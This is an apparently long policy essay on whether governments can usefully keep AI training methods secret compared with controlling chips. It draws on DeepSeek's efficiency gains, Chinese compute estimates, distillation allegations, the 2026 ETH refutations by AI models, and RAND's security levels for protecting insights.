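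DeepSeek saved compute in two ways on R1, the reasoning model that followed. It started from V3's base model, so it did not have to repeat pretraining. It also used a training method, GRPO, that doesn't need the second large model that older methods train to predict how well an answer should score.

At $2 an hour, renting the GPUs for V3's final training run would cost $5.6 million, the figure that made headlines in early 2025. That figure leaves out salaries, data, failed runs, smaller test models and the cost of owning a cluster. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may take a fifth or less of a development program's compute. On that ratio, V3 would have required at least $28 million of compute. It is therefore a mistake to compare $5.6 million with an American company's total budget, but V3's GPU-hours can still be compared with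 Llama's, because both figures count only the compute used to train the model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. A transcript of a private session with investors leaked in July 2026. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but estimates that, for training, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. The allocation would then be worth at most 2,000 GB300s for training. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

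DeepSeek has kept finding savings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that, when working with a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The same paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Training V4-Pro still took a lot of compute. The usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations for its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, just under the European threshold of 10^25.

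*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) is the best guide to DeepSeek's current capabilities. Its base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model solved 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, it scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash comes close to the stronger Fable-5 and GPT-6 Astra in everyday use, but that a gap remains on the hardest tasks and is larger than it appears from its benchmark scores.

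DeepSeek's architecture was new, but the company reports no algorithmic innovation in post-training. It attributes the post-training gains to better data pipelines and to more tasks and more practice attempts in reinforcement learning, and practice attempts use compute. It expects further progress in intelligence to depend on scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together. This suggests that DeepSeek's methods have not freed it from needing chips.

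### The gap in chips

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centers with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each Horinger building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside use. They then inferred the types of chips from records of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

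Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as the Chinese site at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, 5.6 times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives for Horinger. On a logarithmic scale, that difference in electricity explains about two thirds of the gap. The rest comes from better chips, which give Colossus 2 about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. China can build power stations, but it cannot easily buy or make those chips.

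Comparing two sites can give a misleading picture of the countries they are in. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* relays a report that the developer Z.AI has begun operating part of a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent about twelve times Horinger's capacity abroad, which is close to the capacity of Colossus 2.

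The United States still has a large lead in total computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, accounting for both the number of chips and the performance of each. Another Epoch AI analysis projects that Huawei's gap in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, will narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

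Discovering insights, by contrast, takes far less compute than even Horinger has. At its theoretical peak, Horinger could do the arithmetic of the Transformer paper's experiments in under a second. At 30% of that peak, it would take about six hours to do the 10^24 operations that Barnett projects for a typical innovation in 2028. Chinese developers are short of compute for training and serving the largest models, and probably for testing ideas near that size, but they have enough for most of the research that has produced published insights so far.

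### Did scarcity breed efficiency, or does it still bind?

This record can be read as evidence that chip controls backfired because they led Chinese developers to do more with less. Their inventions do reduce the need for what they lacked. DeepSeek has cut the fast memory its models need for each token of text 437-fold since its first model, and fast memory is the component Huawei is shortest of. Cunningham describes a similar case at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The run took an estimated 10^25 operations. Meituan's chips had too little memory, so its engineers designed the model to need less and split the work across the cluster in six ways. Barnett expects researchers to respond to compute caps in general the same way, by turning to insights that take less compute to find and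 that help smaller systems.

It is hard to know how much of this resulted from scarcity. Every company that sells long-running agents wants to save memory, and developers with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips also look for efficiency. Magic, which is not subject to export controls, matched V4-Pro's base model with a fiftieth of the compute. A benchmark gap between two companies also reflects the combined effects of their methods, chips, data and any distillation from a stronger model.

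The other reading is that the shortage still holds Chinese developers back, and the best evidence is their own behavior. Cunningham reports that DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Cunningham calculates that a run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips and about five on the same number of GB300s. With runs that much longer, a team can try far fewer things in a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make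 itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help its developers close the gap.

These readings are compatible. A shortage can push engineers toward efficiency and still leave them worse off than they would be with more chips. The record mostly rules out the strong version of the first reading, in which Chinese developers no longer need the chips. LongCat performs below the leading models, and V4.1-Flash falls behind on the hardest problems.

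No single value of s fits all of this. Know-how has been a very good substitute for compute in reproducing existing capabilities, as Magic's run shows. The two behave more like complements when developers try to reach new capabilities, since the leaders have the same kinds of methods and many more chips to use them on. The second premise is therefore strongest for capabilities at least a year old and for developers who already have plenty of compute. For a state with few chips that is trying to catch up at the frontier, compute is still the scarcer input. Keeping American methods from such a state would slow it somewhat, depending on how many of them it can discover itself, but much less than its shortage of chips already does.

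## How methods spread between developers

The third premise is that governments and developers can contain know-how long enough to matter. AI developers are mostly free to publish what they like, so recent history shows how long an insight stays exclusive when its developer protects it only as much as business requires. A legal restriction would have to keep it exclusive for longer.

### GPT-3 and its imitators

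OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, 2022) traces how other developers came to build similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper but published nothing about it until December 2021, so for a year OpenAI's lead looked longer than it was. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

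The two delays differ so much because the followers lacked different things. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that language models improve so predictably with scale. Groups trying to replicate GPT-3 lacked compute and experienced people. Cottier thinks a team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of that kind, and estimates the total compute cost at about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT. The 23-month delay is therefore weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, since most of the methods were public the whole time.

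Published details saved followers only modest amounts of compute and time. Cottier estimates that disclosing every training setting saves a replicator about 8% of the compute. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped followers up the most. These figures are rough (the two months could be one to six), but they suggest that training settings and code matter most to the followers with the fewest resources.

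Developers already delay publication at times. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for about nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes the delays slowed others significantly but did not estimate by how much.

Cottier guesses that even if OpenAI had kept GPT-3's central insight completely secret, somebody else would have had the same idea after about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is a judgment, because nobody can observe how long the discovery would have taken without publication, though about 30 experts contributed to the study through interviews or emails.

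Open weights spread capability faster than papers do. None of the earlier GPT-3-like models that Cottier identified had widely available weights. After OPT and the similar model BLOOM were released in 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run such a model. Published datasets, smaller models and software tools also make the next model easier to build, which Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". Open releases now help developers in both the United States and China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open-weight models.

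### From o1 to R1

The GPT-3 case shows how methods spread after publication. OpenAI withheld the training details of its first reasoning models, so they are a better guide to how methods spread without publication. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 on December 17, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on the method, on January 20, 2025.

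That is a little over four months after o1-preview and 34 days after o1. Four months is the better measure of how long the method stayed exclusive, because the preview had already shown rivals that the approach worked. But it still understates OpenAI's lead, since OpenAI had the method before it announced a product. The dates also don't show how DeepSeek developed its version. It may have worked backward from what o1 could do, or it may already have had similar research under way.

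Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this kind of catching up to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has done something, others know it is possible and put serious effort into it. Several developers followed o1 within months. Earlier, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

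DeepSeek then made the method public in its R1 paper, and the *DAPO* team released working code less than two months later. The method went from one company's secret to public code in about half a year, and roughly four months of that passed before DeepSeek published.

A company that learns a rival's method still has work to do. Epoch AI points out that even if it understood the rival's innovations on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would be unlikely to do so if they could get other companies' methods in full.

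### Departing staff and theft

Some of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They took their experience with them, including tacit knowledge that papers don't contain. It is hard to measure how long methods take to spread this way because a company has no reason to announce when it first uses something a recruit learned elsewhere.

Staff movement probably favors the leading American companies for now. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave OpenAI for developers with less compute, such as the French company Mistral AI, but that many others move to the companies with the most compute. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, but a single researcher who returns can bring back a method that takes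 a few sentences to explain.

Cottier left espionage out of the 2022 study because it did not seem to have mattered up to then. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) lists it among the American sources of Chinese capability, along with returning staff, smuggled chips and distillation. Successful thieves keep quiet, so how long a method takes to spread this way is usually unknown. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, but someone who already had suitable chips could use stolen training code much sooner.

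### What distillation transfers

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than the single word the teacher picks. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

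Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only its text, but they can send it many questions and train their own model on the good answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. Their paper appeared about two months after o1-preview's release.

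A student trained this way learns the teacher's behavior, including how it works through a problem and what a good answer looks like. The student's developer does not learn how the teacher's developer chose the data, designed the rewards or kept the training run stable. Distillation therefore can't show a follower how to build the teacher's successor. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much leaves developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

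A small model, though, can gain more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model used in the *DAPO* test scored 72.6% on the same mathematics contest after training on R1's outputs, compared with 50% after the DAPO team's reinforcement learning and 79.8% for R1 itself. Smaller models gain less from this training; a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

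Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by far more on narrow ones. It thinks the broad saving is probably smaller than the tenfold gap in compute between many Chinese developers and the leaders. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other work. A model generally needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well in many kinds of setting, and its developer has to build the training environments for that practice.

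### The September 2026 advisory

American companies began to describe large-scale distillation in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, while OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, objected to covert, industrial-scale distillation but defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation.

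On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, announced in NSA's *News & Highlights*. The six companies it names are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government is "likely" aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

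US Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

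In the AsiaOne report, the same American official says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The alleged quantities are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But DeepSeek used far more, 33 trillion tokens, to train V4-Pro, and model outputs don't reveal the memory-saving architectures that Chinese developers designed themselves. Distillation probably explains much of how their finished models behave, but much less of how they pretrain so cheaply. Calling it "the core" of their strategy seems like an overstatement, at least for DeepSeek.

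### How far behind the followers are

A lag in months comes from matching a follower's score to a date in the leader's history. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

lag = D − T

A follower model's lag is the time between its release and the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By this measure, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

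The estimated lag depends on how one handles the jumps between the leader's releases. Suppose the leader scores 100 in January and 110 in July, and a follower scores 108 in October. Matching the follower to the July model gives a lag of three months, and matching it to the January model gives nine. A straight line between the two releases reaches 108 in late May, which gives a lag of just over four months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines because they are symmetric, but notes that they can hide a real change in trend.

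The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results and compares each model with the trend. In May 2026, this method put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was about two months. V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public set of hard science questions (90% against 96%) but far below it on a software test that CAISI keeps private (44% against 78%).

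Other estimates mostly fall in between. One from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), covers only cyber skills.

| What the estimate compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with stricter matching |
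| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier (CAISI) | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills (UK AISI, in Clark) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to make these figures obsolete. When it came out in July 2026, only the two newest American models beat it on a widely used index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, argued that China had caught up. But a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to turn a known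 software flaw into full control of a program, while the strongest American models succeeded 20 times on average.

By December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the same index, with 47 points against the leader's 65. It had ranked fourth until the index switched to harder and less public tests in October, according to a commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng (2026), so part of the drop reflects the new tests. The commentary also says American companies are now trying to stop their capabilities from spreading. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the lag may reach nine months, and blames both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens, it will be hard to separate the effects of the two measures.

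These lags depend on chips, data and training time as well as methods, so they don't measure how long a method stays exclusive to one developer. A follower may learn a method within weeks but need half a year to produce a model that uses it.

### What a publication rule would close

A ban on publishing methods would stop them from spreading through papers, and through training code if the ban covered it. Open weights would need a separate rule. Staff could still change jobs, rivals could still study and distill products, spies could still steal, and other teams could still make the same discovery.

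The o1 case is close to a test of such a rule. OpenAI did not publish its training method, and DeepSeek had a comparable model in about four months. But a ban that also covered DeepSeek would have stopped it from publishing R1's method, which might then have stayed much longer among companies able to work it out themselves. Publication rules probably do more to slow the spread of methods from a few strong developers to everyone else than to protect the leader from its nearest rival.

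A rough calculation shows how the open channels limit the gain. Suppose a strong rival would need six months on average to discover an insight independently, six months to learn it from products or former staff, and one month to pick it up from a paper. Only the first number comes from Cottier, and the others are invented. If each channel has a constant chance of working each month, independently of the others, the monthly rates add up:

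1/6 + 1/6 + 1 = 4/3

The insight then stays exclusive for three-quarters of a month on average. Without the paper, the sum is 1/3 and the average rises to three months. Also stopping every leak would raise it to six months, the most any secrecy rule could achieve.

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a six-month lead in every method is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute. That advantage is small next to the tenfold differences in chips between leading American and Chinese developers. In 2022, Cottier similarly recommended putting most effort into limiting access to compute and some into limiting the spread of insights. Cottier expected secrecy to become more important if compute became cheaper while leading models stayed closed, but thought limiting the spread of AI would then be harder overall.

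## What changes when AI systems do the research

Cottier guessed that an insight would take about six months to rediscover, assuming that people would do the work. Much of the case for secrecy rests on the same assumption, since employers and governments can bind people to silence. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. If AI systems can do the research, a rival needs a capable model and enough chips instead of those people, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to work far less well.

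### Two refutations in October

The clearest test so far comes from theoretical computer science. In the problem 3-SAT, an algorithm must decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that the ETH was true.

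An internal Anthropic model found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT on October 16, 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model wrote 14 million tokens with no human input, and the company's researchers then worked with it on the presentation. OpenAI had its own refutation in a manuscript dated October 25. Both companies announced their results on October 26, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

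If Anthropic's model refuted ETH first, its result stayed exclusive for nine days at most. If OpenAI's model was first, the gap was probably short too. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, and OpenAI would hardly have left out a refutation of ETH that was ready to publish. So the two models probably refuted a 27-year-old hypothesis within about three weeks of each other. Most likely, both companies' models became good enough at about the same time. When an insight comes within reach this way, developers with comparable models will find it independently within a short time, however well each of them keeps its own secrets.

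Both refutations came from unreleased models at two of the leading companies, so they don't show that a developer several months behind could have done the same. The case is also famous partly because two models succeeded. OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given in the work behind the October 6 release, so nobody can rely on a model to find a particular result. Giving another company's model the 372 problems without the solutions and counting how many it solves would measure rediscovery better.

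Simpler proofs followed quickly. Two days after the announcements, the theorist Lance Fortnow linked to two of them, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches.

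These proofs are evidence of how fast people absorb a published result. They are weak evidence about rediscovery, because by then everyone knew that ETH was false. Even if Anthropic had announced only that a fast algorithm existed and kept the algorithm itself secret, other researchers would have known to stop trying to prove ETH and start looking for the algorithm.

### Why training methods are harder to check

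Mathematics is unusually easy to check. Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so a model can find out whether it has succeeded without human help. A working attack on a cipher is also easy to confirm, which helps explain the codebreaking discoveries that AI models made in 2026. A result can be verified before people understand it. The page for Anthropic's paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts", and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data, which it has asked outside experts to help explain.

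To find out whether a new training method produces better models, someone has to train models with and without it and compare them, because no proof can settle the question. In *Public Data for Health*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) observe that AI has begun to add knowledge in fields where researchers can verify a breakthrough without new data, such as parts of mathematics, but they expect many advances against disease to require more observations of the world. AI research also needs new data, but its experiments run on chips, so an AI system with enough compute can conduct them itself.

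The difference in compute is large. If Anthropic's model uses a trillion parameters for each token, 14 million tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^19 operations at the usual two operations per parameter, slightly fewer than the experiments in the Transformer paper. Barnett projects that a typical pretraining innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, more than 30,000 times as many as the 14 million tokens. Neither the token estimate nor Barnett's projection includes any failed attempts.

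Some AI insights resemble the ETH case. Nine innovations in Barnett's catalog only rearrange the same arithmetic, so an AI system can check that the new program gives the same answers and measure its speed without training anything. Secrecy will probably fail first for this kind of insight. For most of the other innovations in the catalog, an AI system that has the right idea still has to test it, and small experiments can be misleading when a method's benefits grow with scale.

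A training method also has to work at sizes that people use, which the new 3-SAT algorithms do not. OpenAI's running time is roughly 2 to the power of

n × log log n / √log n

up to a constant in the exponent. The factor after n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis. But with logarithms to base 2 it is still one half at n = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The refutations show that models can make deep discoveries independently. They are much weaker evidence that a model could work out a rival's training recipe.

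### How much of AI research is automated

Google DeepMind has given two somewhat different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. In November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The accounts could both be right if the effect is very recent, but the October one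 is better evidence because it includes measurements.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) mainly measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which matter more here because much of research is deciding what to try next.

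METR staff also assessed Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of those involved thought progress on well-specified tasks had likely sped up about twofold, but objects that the public received the conclusion without the evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of measured work in August 2026. That figure does not test whether AI can outperform human researchers, as the title of EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) notes.

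When Pachocki released OpenAI's loss record, the accompanying post suggested that AI could conceivably bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The faster fall in loss that METR calculated doesn't show that this surge has begun. Like mathematics, pretraining has a clear measure of success, since an AI system can check whether a change reduced the loss. But each test uses compute, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave open how far having more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

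These reports suggest that AI does much of the coding at leading developers and may have doubled the speed of some of their work, while people still direct most of the work.

### What automation does to the value of a secret

Automation could make know-how controls obsolete, or it could make early secrecy and weight security more urgent. To see why both are possible, suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and that a rival needs six months to rediscover each of the leader's methods. Suppose also that automated research doubles the pace of progress, so that efficiency improves ninefold a year instead.

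| Who has automated research | Time to rediscover | Leader's yearly gain | Leader's advantage, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 3-fold | 1.7 |
| Only the leader | 6 months | 9-fold | 3.0 |
| Both | 3 months | 9-fold | 1.7 |
| Both, and rediscovery has become easy | 1 month | 9-fold | 1.2 |

The leader's advantage from secrecy is the yearly gain raised to the power of the delay in years, so a six-month delay at a ninefold yearly gain gives a threefold advantage (9^(1/2) = 3). When automation speeds up both sides equally, secrecy keeps its value. If both sides work twice as fast, for example, each secret lasts half as long, but the leader makes twice as much progress each month. Secrecy loses value if AI systems are especially good at rediscovering methods, and gains value while only the leader has such systems.

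### If models can rediscover methods

The argument that controls on know-how will become obsolete is that anyone with a model capable of AI research can use it to rediscover much of what a government might try to hide, even if every engineer keeps silent and every paper stays unpublished. A ban on human research would not prevent this either. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and that one able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running. On this view, governments should guard the weights of research-capable models, and the chips that run those models and test their ideas, instead of individual methods.

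If AI progress still requires large test runs, chip controls will slow automated researchers as they slow people, because a rival with few chips will have many of its automated researchers waiting for results. If a model can make most of its progress by reasoning and small tests, a few chips may be enough. Inspectors would then have to watch even small clusters and either detect AI research among permitted uses or verify that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks containment may be prohibitively difficult at that stage and would rather prevent such models from being trained. Deleting a model afterwards might not reassure other governments, because it would be hard to prove that no copy remained.

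The main reply is that rivals have to obtain a capable model first. Most estimates put Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier. A follower that reached today's level would still need time to run experiments, and a secret could delay it in the meantime. The low success rate on OpenAI's list of problems also suggests that some methods would take much longer to rediscover than others. Know-how controls could therefore remain useful for some months after the first research-capable models appear, though their value would fall as such models spread.

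### If the leader automates first

The case for early secrecy focuses on the period when one developer or country has automated its research and others have not. In the example above, the same six-month delay is worth a threefold advantage in compute during this period, compared with 1.7-fold before automation. The methods for building an automated researcher would be especially valuable secrets, and a government that wanted to contain them would have to act before they spread. Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. If a model finds a method by itself and a small team puts it to use, fewer employees can carry it to a competitor.

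But this period may be short, and no company can extend it alone. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted ETH without each other's secrets, and a third company with a similar model could presumably have done the same. If several developers learn to automate research independently, secrecy at one of them would do little to extend the period. Early secrecy would also make it harder for governments to tell how far automation had gone, and so when to act. Brinsa's complaint about the Anthropic assessment is an early example of that problem.

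The argument for better weight security is stronger. A stolen model that can do AI research, unlike an ordinary one, could help the thief build its successor and rediscover methods that the theft missed. A small group could run the model but would lack the compute to test many of its ideas or train the successor. A state with large data centers could do all three, so stolen weights would be most useful to the rivals that chip controls had constrained least.

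## Keeping know-how secret compared with controlling chips

Protecting algorithmic methods requires different security from protecting model weights. The most detailed study of how to protect methods is a RAND report that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. Its results rest mainly on expert judgment. Ten experts met in San Francisco for a two-day workshop in May 2025, and another ten contributed in writing. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgments to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary, then revised those levels.

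### How insights leak

The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, ranging from attacks on outdated software to bribery. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. Most of the other six rely on people seeing an insight or passing it on in words, as when a visitor reads it off a screen or a former employee describes it. Someone who glimpses a screen could learn the whole of a short method, but would be at most a small step closer to stealing weights.

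Workshop participants considered human sources the most serious threat. These include recruited spies and employees who say too much at a conference or a party. Only three of the 20 experts specialized in this kind of attack, so the ranking doesn't simply reflect specialists worrying about their own field. The experts also thought even the weakest attackers could use several of the 44 methods, which exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

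AI tools can leak insights too. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show an employee a method that the company meant to keep from them.

### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main additions |
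|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encryption, intrusion detection |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, staff training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of recruits, monitoring for unusual behavior, no personal devices |
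| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Offline networks, separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work, staff confined to one compartment |

Compartmentalization, or dividing information so that each person sees only the part they need, is the main defense from level 2 upward. In the study's example, the training team at an imaginary company has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the saving depends on the training data.

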